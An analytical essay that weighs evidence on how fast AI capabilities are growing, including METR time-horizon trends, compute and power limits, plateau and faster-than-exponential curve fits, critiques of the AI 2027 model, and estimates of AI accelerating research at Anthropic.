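| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | about 1.7× |
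| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3.5× |

The first three rows are consistent, since 3.5 times the money at 1.5 times the performance per dollar buys about 5 times the compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the growth of training compute. The largest training run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so the fivefold rate is less certain for the past year than for earlier years.

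Estimates of how fast chips become more cost-effective also differ. The May article uses a historical rate of about 30% a year, while the dashboard shows 49% a year since 2023. In the dashboard's data, cost-effectiveness barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Growth in algorithmic efficiency is the least certain figure. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year. They calculated it from the growth in horizons that compute didn't explain, so any error in γ or in the horizons affects this estimate. Multiplying 3.5-fold growth in efficiency by fivefold growth in compute gives 17.5-fold growth in effective compute, well above the tenfold that Genewein and colleagues call conservative.

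### How long the inputs can keep growing

Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Unless they compensate by using more chips at once, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

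Chips may be scarcer by then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Because their share is still that small, they have been able to expand faster than the industry. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the total.

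Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that speed-up, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies would still be adding chips, and both the chips and researchers' methods would keep improving.

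Electricity and construction also limit the pace. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To reach the company's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, capacity would have to grow about 2.5 times a year. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which makes the next two years easier to predict than later ones. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, capacity at a single site would grow a little over twofold a year, so fivefold annual growth in training compute would require companies to train across several sites or for longer.

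Infobae reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, saw no evidence that compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how slower compute growth would affect time horizons, using OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, under which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. The forecast depends on a tight link between compute and horizons, which recent acceleration has called into question. So it probably overstates the delay if AI can speed up research by itself.

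### Does rising spending hide diminishing returns?

The time horizon can keep doubling at a steady rate while the return on each dollar falls. With γ at 0.45, each doubling takes 4.6 times as much effective compute as the last. If better methods and cheaper chips don't supply all of that increase, developers have to spend more, and a chart of horizons against release dates doesn't show that spending.

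In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looks for this effect in a 2025 METR chart. He divides the cost of running a model on a task by the hours the task takes a person. At the task length where each model's hourly cost was lowest, that cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon.

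Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that unsustainable growth in inference spending accounts for part of METR's trend, and that practical use will lag further and further behind it. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart included only a few models, and its prices for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high.

Epoch AI answers that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate these savings, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on tests than in other work.

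Both arguments can be right, because one is about new abilities and the other about old ones. Suppose a newly possible task costs ten times as much with AI as with a person. If the cost falls sevenfold a year, AI becomes the cheaper option after about 14 months. As long as each new ability starts out ten times too expensive, the affordable horizon (the length of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than a person) stays about 14 months behind the record and doubles just as fast. If the starting premium doubles every year, the delay grows by about four months a year, and a horizon that doubles every four months on METR's chart takes five and a half months to double for affordable tasks. Both premiums are invented for illustration. We can't tell from Ord's data which of these is happening, because he didn't plot hourly cost against release date.

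## The argument that progress will level off

Limits on chips, electricity and money will probably slow AI progress eventually, but they don't show when. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania looked for signs of a slowdown in METR's data. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argues that the data supports a plateau about as well as it supports further exponential growth. The paper uses 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

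### An inflection point in June 2025

The inflection point of a logistic curve is where it stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. METR's original paper had considered such a curve and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted their own:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and timing. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

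At that point a logistic curve has reached exactly half its ceiling. On METR's older tasks, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 92 minutes, according to a discussion under a LessWrong post by tdko, and Grok 4 (July) had about 110. So half the ceiling must be around 100 minutes, and the ceiling around 200, or 3 hours 20 minutes. The ceiling can't be very different, because the curve typically missed the 15 horizons by only about 5 minutes.

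METR's estimate for one model was already above that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and isn't on the paper's list, although The Decoder had reported METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes in December. The true value could have been below the ceiling, since a January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the ceiling. Its estimate of 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above it. Claude Mythos Preview followed with at least 16 hours.

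Some of the gap comes from METR's switch to a new task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5 hours 10 minutes. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is still just above that.

### Why the newest models decide the curve

The fit went wrong largely because it minimised squared errors in minutes. A curve that is 50% too low misses a model's 200-minute horizon by 100 minutes, which adds 10,000 to the total squared error, but it misses a 4-minute horizon by only 2 minutes, which adds 4. If a curve were 50% off for all 15 models, the four that came out between April and November 2025 would account for about nine-tenths of the total error, and the other 11, which cover six years, would hardly affect the fit.

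The older models have little effect on the fit. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and a slope that fits the 2025 models gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, which is at least ten times too short. When errors are measured in squared minutes, that miss adds about as much to the total error as missing GPT-5's horizon by five minutes.

METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 50% miss counts the same at any length. This suits the data better than fitting raw minutes, because the errors are proportional to the horizons, at roughly a factor of two in each direction. An estimate of 4 minutes might be off by a few minutes, while one of 200 might be off by an hour or more. Least squares on raw minutes would therefore give the most weight to the horizons with the largest errors. The logarithmic fit gives GPT-2 as much weight as the newest model,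 but limiting the fit to recent models avoids that.

Only one model in the recent data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, suggests a slowdown. The horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 137 for GPT-5 in under four months, a gain of 45 minutes. It then rose by only 25 minutes, to 162, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a little over three months. At the earlier exponential pace, Codex-Max would have reached about 197 minutes, so it fell short by 18%. Relative comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves, but according to METR's note, it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that growth had passed its midpoint.

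### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge, Bastani and Bastani's second formula gives a reason for the plateau. It treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what a base model can do:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The base capability *b* and the quality of reasoning *r* both follow logistic curves, with *r* set to zero for models without reasoning. The two multiply because reasoning greatly improves a good base model but is useless without one.

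In this account, base models improved exponentially while companies added data and made the models larger, then levelled off when further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning models arrived in time to keep the overall trend going. In the fitted curves, the inflection point for base models falls on 21 November 2024, about two months after o1-preview, and the one for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

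The paper's theorem covers the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. If three curves each grow 2.7-fold a year at first, their product grows 20-fold a year. Growth slows to 7.4-fold a year once the first curve flattens, and to 2.7-fold once the second does. After the last curve's inflection point, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling. Growth can continue after the last curve flattens only if there is another curve, which means another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

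Ge, Bastani and Bastani therefore read METR's forecast as a bet that breakthroughs will keep coming. They agree that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but see no guarantee that this will continue, and they leave the question to people who know the field better.

That is a useful way to think about the trend, but the theorem doesn't match the history very well. All its curves are rising from the start, so growth can only slow as they flatten one by one, whereas METR's record sped up in 2024. The formula with base models and reasoning can produce a speed-up, because the second factor starts contributing when reasoning models appear. A third factor could do the same, and the data up to November 2025 can't rule that out.

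The plateau is also an assumption, not a finding. Ge, Bastani and Bastani say it is "baked into" their model, since every logistic curve levels off. Their data could affect only the estimated date of the plateau, and included little more than a year of reasoning models.

Later results went above this forecast too. Doubling Codex-Max's 162 minutes every seven months gives a little under six hours in early July 2026, so the combined curve must be at about that level when it leaves the exponential. By then the reasoning factor is past its midpoint and can at most double. Unless the base curve still has a lot of growth left, the ceiling is around 12 hours, or perhaps 18 on METR's newer tasks. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May. If the best models can now finish tasks about a working week long, as Faisal relayed in November, they are well past either figure. METR's original seven-month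 exponential, which the S-curves were meant to challenge, was also too low.

### How well the curves fitted

The paper compares its curves by mean squared error. The square root of that figure is easier to interpret because it gives a curve's typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
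| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has clearly the smallest error in the table, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani call the comparison unfair. They fitted that curve by minimising the same error that the table reports. METR minimised errors in the logarithm, and the three two-part formulas were fitted to maximise the probability of the models' actual passes and failures on METR's tasks. The last row shows how much this matters. The formula with two exponentials has eight times the error of METR's single exponential, even though it includes the single exponential as a special case, with γ₂ set to zero. It could not have done worse if both fits had minimised the same error.

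Ge, Bastani and Bastani also measure every error on the same 15 models they used to fit the curves, and their two-part formulas have more parameters than METR's line, which helps the formulas match past data. They acknowledge both problems and say the forecasts should be judged for accuracy against later data. Epoch AI avoided the first problem in its comparison of eight curves by scoring predictions for later models.

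The preprint calls continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint" and offers the plateau as an alternative. A later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract makes the same claims. The stated aim is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast. The evidence supports that modest aim much better than it supports the title's claim.

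### Scott Alexander's reply

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the paper first in a mock hall of fame for people who saw an S-curve too soon. He reproduces a chart that compares the paper's projection with the next model released, to show that the trend hadn't levelled off when the paper projected it would.

Second place goes to the solar power forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Year after year, the forecasters expected installations to level off, but installations kept growing. Third place goes to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly projected that the decline was about to slow. Alexander notes that the decline may have stopped in South Korea last year, though not in Colombia or Chile.

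In *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a LessWrong thread about Opus 4.5, one participant expected to lose a bet that AI time horizons would plateau before reaching eight hours.

These cases show that a sense that growth has gone on too long is a poor guide to when it will stop. Alexander picked them because the forecasts failed, so they aren't evidence of how often such forecasts fail. He also gives examples of growth that did level off. Epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop something faster. That history is very close to the stacked S-curves in the paper, and someone who predicted the end of progress with each new generation would have been wrong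 every time but the last.

### Lindy's law and the 22% estimate

Alexander agrees that no exponential lasts forever, and thinks the best way to predict when one will end is to understand what drives it. He thinks that understanding is incomplete for AI, because forecasters know what data centres cost but not why scaling laws work or how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has.

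He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend is seven years old and has even odds of lasting another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

That figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life already over is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted *t* years will end within another *s* years only if that share is more than t/(t + s), and the probability of this is s/(t + s). With t = 7 and s = 2, the result is 2/9, or 22%. (This is the Pareto distribution that Alexander mentions, while admitting that he doesn't know what it means for AI.)

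The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander says we should count from the last time the trend changed shape, but progress sped up in 2024, well after his starting date.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his date for the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when progress sped up | 2 years | 50% |

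The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People study METR's chart because growth has been spectacular, and trends may attract the most attention at a particular stage. The rule also leaves out everything known about AI, including the limits on compute and power that could slow progress and the use of AI in research that could speed it up. Even if the 22% is right, it isn't the chance of a plateau, because a trend can also end by getting steeper.

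Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of the process, with figures for data centres and algorithms, or explain why they reject Lindy's law. That is a fair demand for such a strong claim, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani say only that a plateau is plausible. Lindy's law doesn't give much support to confident long-range extrapolation either, since it gives a seven-year-old trend a 58% chance of lasting another five years.

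### Why a missed date doesn't rule out a plateau

Doubling a logistic curve's ceiling barely changes its early, near-exponential part and delays the inflection point by one doubling time, or about four months at the recent pace. New records can therefore rule out low ceilings, such as 200 minutes, but they provide little evidence for or against high ones.

Suppose the true ceiling is 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. If time horizons double every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the inflection point would come in mid-2028. A model with a 40-hour horizon today would be at 2% of the ceiling, and growth would be only 2% slower than on a pure exponential, a difference that no existing measurement could detect.

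Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a related point about Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He thinks much of the recent gain probably came from adding tools such as code interpreters and harnesses, not from larger models. He sees no proof that more spending would continue the trend indefinitely. If he is right about the tools, they are another S-curve in the stack. They would explain why the plateau didn't arrive when the paper's two curves implied it would, and they could also level off.

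An approaching ceiling would first show up as a longer doubling time. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate falls linearly as the level rises toward the ceiling, so a four-month doubling time becomes 5.3 months at a quarter of the ceiling and eight months at half the ceiling, the inflection point. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 already extends to 5.3 months. A slowdown might therefore go unnoticed until the best models were a quarter of the way to the ceiling, about six months before the inflection point.

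## The argument that progress is faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. One reason is that an AI system that could do every task people can do would, by definition, have no upper limit on its time horizon. Doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity, so the doublings would have to come faster at some point for such a system to exist. The other reason is that AI may speed up AI research, so that each generation of models shortens the wait for the next.

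### Horizons without an upper limit

METR made the argument about infinite horizons in its original paper. Suppose an artificial general intelligence (AGI) succeeds at least 80% of the time at every task that human experts can do. Its success rate is then at least 80% at every task length, so its 80% horizon is infinite. If a company ever releases such a system, the trend has to reach infinity by the release date, which an exponential never does.

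*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* develops this argument. It appeared in AI Futures Notes, the newsletter of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI would only have to handle everything that people can do to have an infinite horizon. An infinite horizon would sound absurd if it measured a task's inherent difficulty, since some tasks may be too hard for any AI.

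AI Futures adds two conditions that METR doesn't impose. The AI has to finish as quickly as a typical person doing similar work, and it can use only its share of the available computing power. Longer tasks therefore come with more time and compute. An AI that plans better than people might succeed more often on long tasks than on short ones. Alternatively, its success rate might fall with task length but level off above 80%. It might also drop below 80% at some extreme length, which would make the horizon enormous but finite. AI Futures considers this last possibility less likely than the other two but doesn't rule it out.

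A thought experiment makes the infinite horizon more plausible. Human programmers who worked 100 times faster than normal could make 100 separate attempts at a task in the time allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which reaches 80% when *p* is only 1.6%. So they would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length where ordinary programmers succeed at least 1.6% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can tell which one worked.

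The argument doesn't establish when the doublings will start to get shorter. Growth could stay exponential for years and steepen only in the last few months before AGI. AI Futures accepts that this is possible but expects the change earlier. The argument also assumes that someone will build AGI, so it isn't evidence against an earlier plateau. METR's fitted curve gives a finite horizon if success falls even slightly as tasks get longer, so METR's chart might never show an infinite one.

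### Making each doubling easier than the last

In the AI Futures model, each doubling of the horizon requires *d* times as much growth in effective compute (counted in factors of ten) as the previous doubling, where *d* is called the doubling difficulty growth factor. Horizons grow exponentially when *d* is 1 and faster than exponentially when *d* is below 1, because each doubling is then easier than the last. The original model gave 45% weight to a version with *d* = 0.9 and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth.

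If effective compute grows at a constant rate, *d* = 0.9 makes each doubling take 10% less time. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. The next two take 3.6 and 3.24 months, and the total for *n* doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As *n* increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If every doubling instead takes 4 months, the total is 4*n* months, which grows without limit.

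| Doublings | Growth of the horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 80 months | 35 months |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion times | 200 months | 39.8 months |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | 40 months |

A 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months would reach about six working years after 40 months, when the faster-than-exponential curve becomes infinite. The two curves are hard to tell apart in the first year. Three doublings take 12 months on the exponential curve and 10.8 months on the faster one, a difference well within the usual error in METR's estimate for a single model.

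AI Futures also gives a reason why doublings might get easier as tasks get longer. Going from 1-minute to 2-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Long projects use these skills repeatedly, and the skills transfer well between projects, so improving them should extend the horizon a lot. However, developers have far fewer year-long projects than short exercises to train on, which could make later doublings harder.

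Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, tried to quantify his intuition before checking what his estimates implied for *d*. They implied a *d* of about 0.93 when he compared the step from 1 hour to 4 hours with the step from 1 week to 4 weeks, and about 0.7 when he compared the step from 1 week to 4 weeks with the step from 1 year to 4 years. That suggests growth close to exponential now and much faster growth later, which a constant *d* can't represent. AI Futures kept *d* constant because it found no better formula that was similarly simple, and chose a median of 0.92 for its next model. Lifland doesn't consider his estimates strong evidence, but there is little other evidence available.

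Small changes in *d* have very large effects. With a first doubling of 4 months:

| *d* | Time for ten doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 21 months | 27 months |
| 0.90 | 26 months | 40 months |
| 0.92 | 28 months | 50 months |
| 0.95 | 32 months | 80 months |
| 0.98 | 37 months | 200 months |
| 1.00 | 40 months | never |
| 1.05 | 50 months | never |

In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR accepts there is a good argument for an infinite horizon at AGI. But it warns that AI Futures' date for the first fully automated programmer can fall anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on which plausible value of *d* is used, and that there is little data on which value is right.

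### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. The model forecasts when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

One of titotal's objections is that the formula for when the horizon becomes infinite ignores the present horizon. The formula gives that time as t₁/(1 − d), where *t₁* is the time the first doubling takes, so a model that can manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can manage 15 minutes. AI Futures replied that the doubling time should depend on how capable models are, so a less capable model should start further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. With *d* = 0.9 and a 4-month doubling at 15 minutes, the doubling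 at 15 nanoseconds would take more than 14 years.

That answers the objection, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the current doubling time. METR's published estimates range from 89 to 196 days, depending on which models are included. With *d* = 0.9, the forecast reaches infinity in 29 months using the shortest estimate and in 64 months using the longest.

Titotal also found that the model made no sense when run backwards, because it implied that AI had made researchers slower in the past than they would have been with no AI at all. The cause was an error in the code. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, and the code used the geometric mean of those figures, 3.06, as the halfway value. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the added speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Correcting this error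 alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

Corrections prompted by titotal and another reviewer, Peter Johnson, together with a few of AI Futures' own, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's parameters. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These figures come from the part of the model that extends METR's trend. Titotal also pointed out, and Lifland confirmed, that a widely shared chart had not come from the model. AI Futures later found a separate error in the chart's code, which made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier instead of each doubling of the horizon.

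A shift of more than two years doesn't refute faster-than-exponential growth. AI Futures now thinks it should have given such growth more than 45% weight, because of the conceptual argument rather than the data. It agrees with titotal that many different curves fit METR's record. Titotal drew two curves that were almost identical over the past, but by 2030 one had become infinite and the other had reached a time horizon of only a few months.

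Titotal and AI Futures disagree about what to do with a model like that. Titotal wants a forecast to have strong theoretical support or a good record against data before anyone bases decisions on it, and recommends plans that would work under many different futures. AI Futures replies that people have to make some assumption about AI when they decide, for example, whether to start law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it doesn't justify much confidence in a particular year.

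### A hyperbola fitted to METR's data

A 2025 LessWrong post fitted a hyperbola to METR's horizons and reported that it matched them much better than an exponential did, with a total squared error of 0.21 compared with 1.29. The better fit seemed to be evidence that horizons would soon become infinite.

Another LessWrong user checked the code and found that the comparison was unfair. The post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and measured both errors on the horizons. When the reviewer fitted the exponential to the horizons too, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The hyperbola also did much worse than the exponential when both were fitted to the logarithms. The original author accepted the correction and edited the post. A similar problem favoured an S-curve in the plateau forecast by Ge, Bastani and Bastani.

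The correction removes the evidence for a hyperbola, but it doesn't show that growth will stay exponential. The reviewer also tried an S-curve and a curve that speeds up more gently than the hyperbola. By eye, both fit about as well as the exponential, though the S-curve predicts much slower growth from here and the other curve predicts much faster growth.

### Comparing AI with people at every length

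People also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5 when METR first tested it. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring a model by the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's testers. For GPT-5, this was about 4.5 hours.

To find it, the post looks for the point where the two success curves cross. Let *h* and β be the model's 50% horizon and slope, and *h′* and β′ those of the human testers. The curves cross at a task length *T* given by

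log T = (β log h − β′ log h′)/(β − β′)

When the model's slope falls to the human slope, the denominator reaches zero and *T* becomes infinite. This can happen even if the model still fails more often on longer tasks, as long as people's success rate falls just as fast. METR's 50% horizon becomes infinite only if longer tasks are no harder for the model than shorter ones, which the post describes as unrealistic.

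Between the first models and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's. In a statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters, a hyperbola received 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon and an exponential 1%. For METR's horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead, with 55%. According to the post, these results change a lot depending on which models are included.

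The measure is unstable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 440 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was so long because its slope was close to the human one. On the post's scale, the slope was 0.38 for people, 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for Codex-Max. According to the fitted curves, people and Opus 4.5 would each succeed only a few times in a million attempts at tasks of 444 billion minutes.

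METR has said that its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so they may be a weak standard. The testers' fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks is 22%. If better-motivated people would complete 50% of those tasks, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes, slightly less than Codex-Max's 39. The measure is weak evidence about the shape of AI progress because it changes this much with one assumption about people. It does show a problem with waiting for a year-long 50% horizon before calling AI human-level, because people might not reach 50% on such tasks either.

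### AI that speeds up AI research

For AI research to feed on itself, AI's help has to grow faster than the difficulty of further progress. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 10% more research than the last, while better models make the research 20% faster. The next doubling then takes 1.1/1.2, or about 92%, as long. If the models make research only 5% faster, it takes about 105% as long, and growth is slower than exponential. (These percentages are invented.)

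A single speed-up doesn't make growth faster than exponential either. If AI makes all research twice as fast and then speeds it up no further, the doubling time halves once and stays there, so growth is exponential again at a higher rate. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster growth since 2024 will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of developers' compute.

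METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence of feedback. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still direct the research and that most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

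The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The later estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 are higher, which could mean that the feedback is getting stronger, but the estimates used different sets of models, and METR's interval includes all three.

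Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than extra compute or other inputs. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

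METR has been more critical of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already passed an early-warning threshold. METR also thinks the public version of that risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised an analysis from Anthropic.

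Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

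Staff could be right about the 12 times even if the company is only about twice as fast. If AI makes people 12 times faster at work that used to take half their time, and no faster at the rest, the whole job goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the whole job would only go twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, applies similar reasoning to the amount of code Anthropic produces. If every project needs a fixed amount of other work, and that work used to take half the time, faster coding can't more than double the output of code. If output rises more than that, the extra code probably goes into less valuable projects. One example in the discussion of Kwa's post is a team that tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

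The feedback can therefore stall unless AI takes over more of the work that people still do. Choosing a research direction is a likely obstacle because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

Naam argues that data from inside AI companies already contradicts the steepest forecasts. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam thinks the gap is widening. This is evidence against feedback in which AI soon does most of the research by itself. It doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, since Naam used little data from that company, and an AI assistant can speed up research without completing long projects alone.

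How fast the feedback compounds matters more than the size of the speed-up so far. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the past year. If each further two years' worth takes half as long as the one before, all the later steps together take one more year, which is similar to the extrapolation Cotra describes. If each step is instead 10% shorter than the last, they take nine years. METR's assessment covers only one such step, so it doesn't show how much shorter the next will be.

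## Whether the trend holds outside software tests

Most of the evidence for exponential growth comes from programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The acceleration didn't show up in Epoch AI's WeirdML V2 data. Models might be improving more slowly in other fields, and gains on tests might not carry over to people's work.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks, not from new tests. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human completion times, so METR estimated those too. Where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed that success rates fall with task length as steeply as they do on METR's own tasks.

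| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics contests, science questions | about 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

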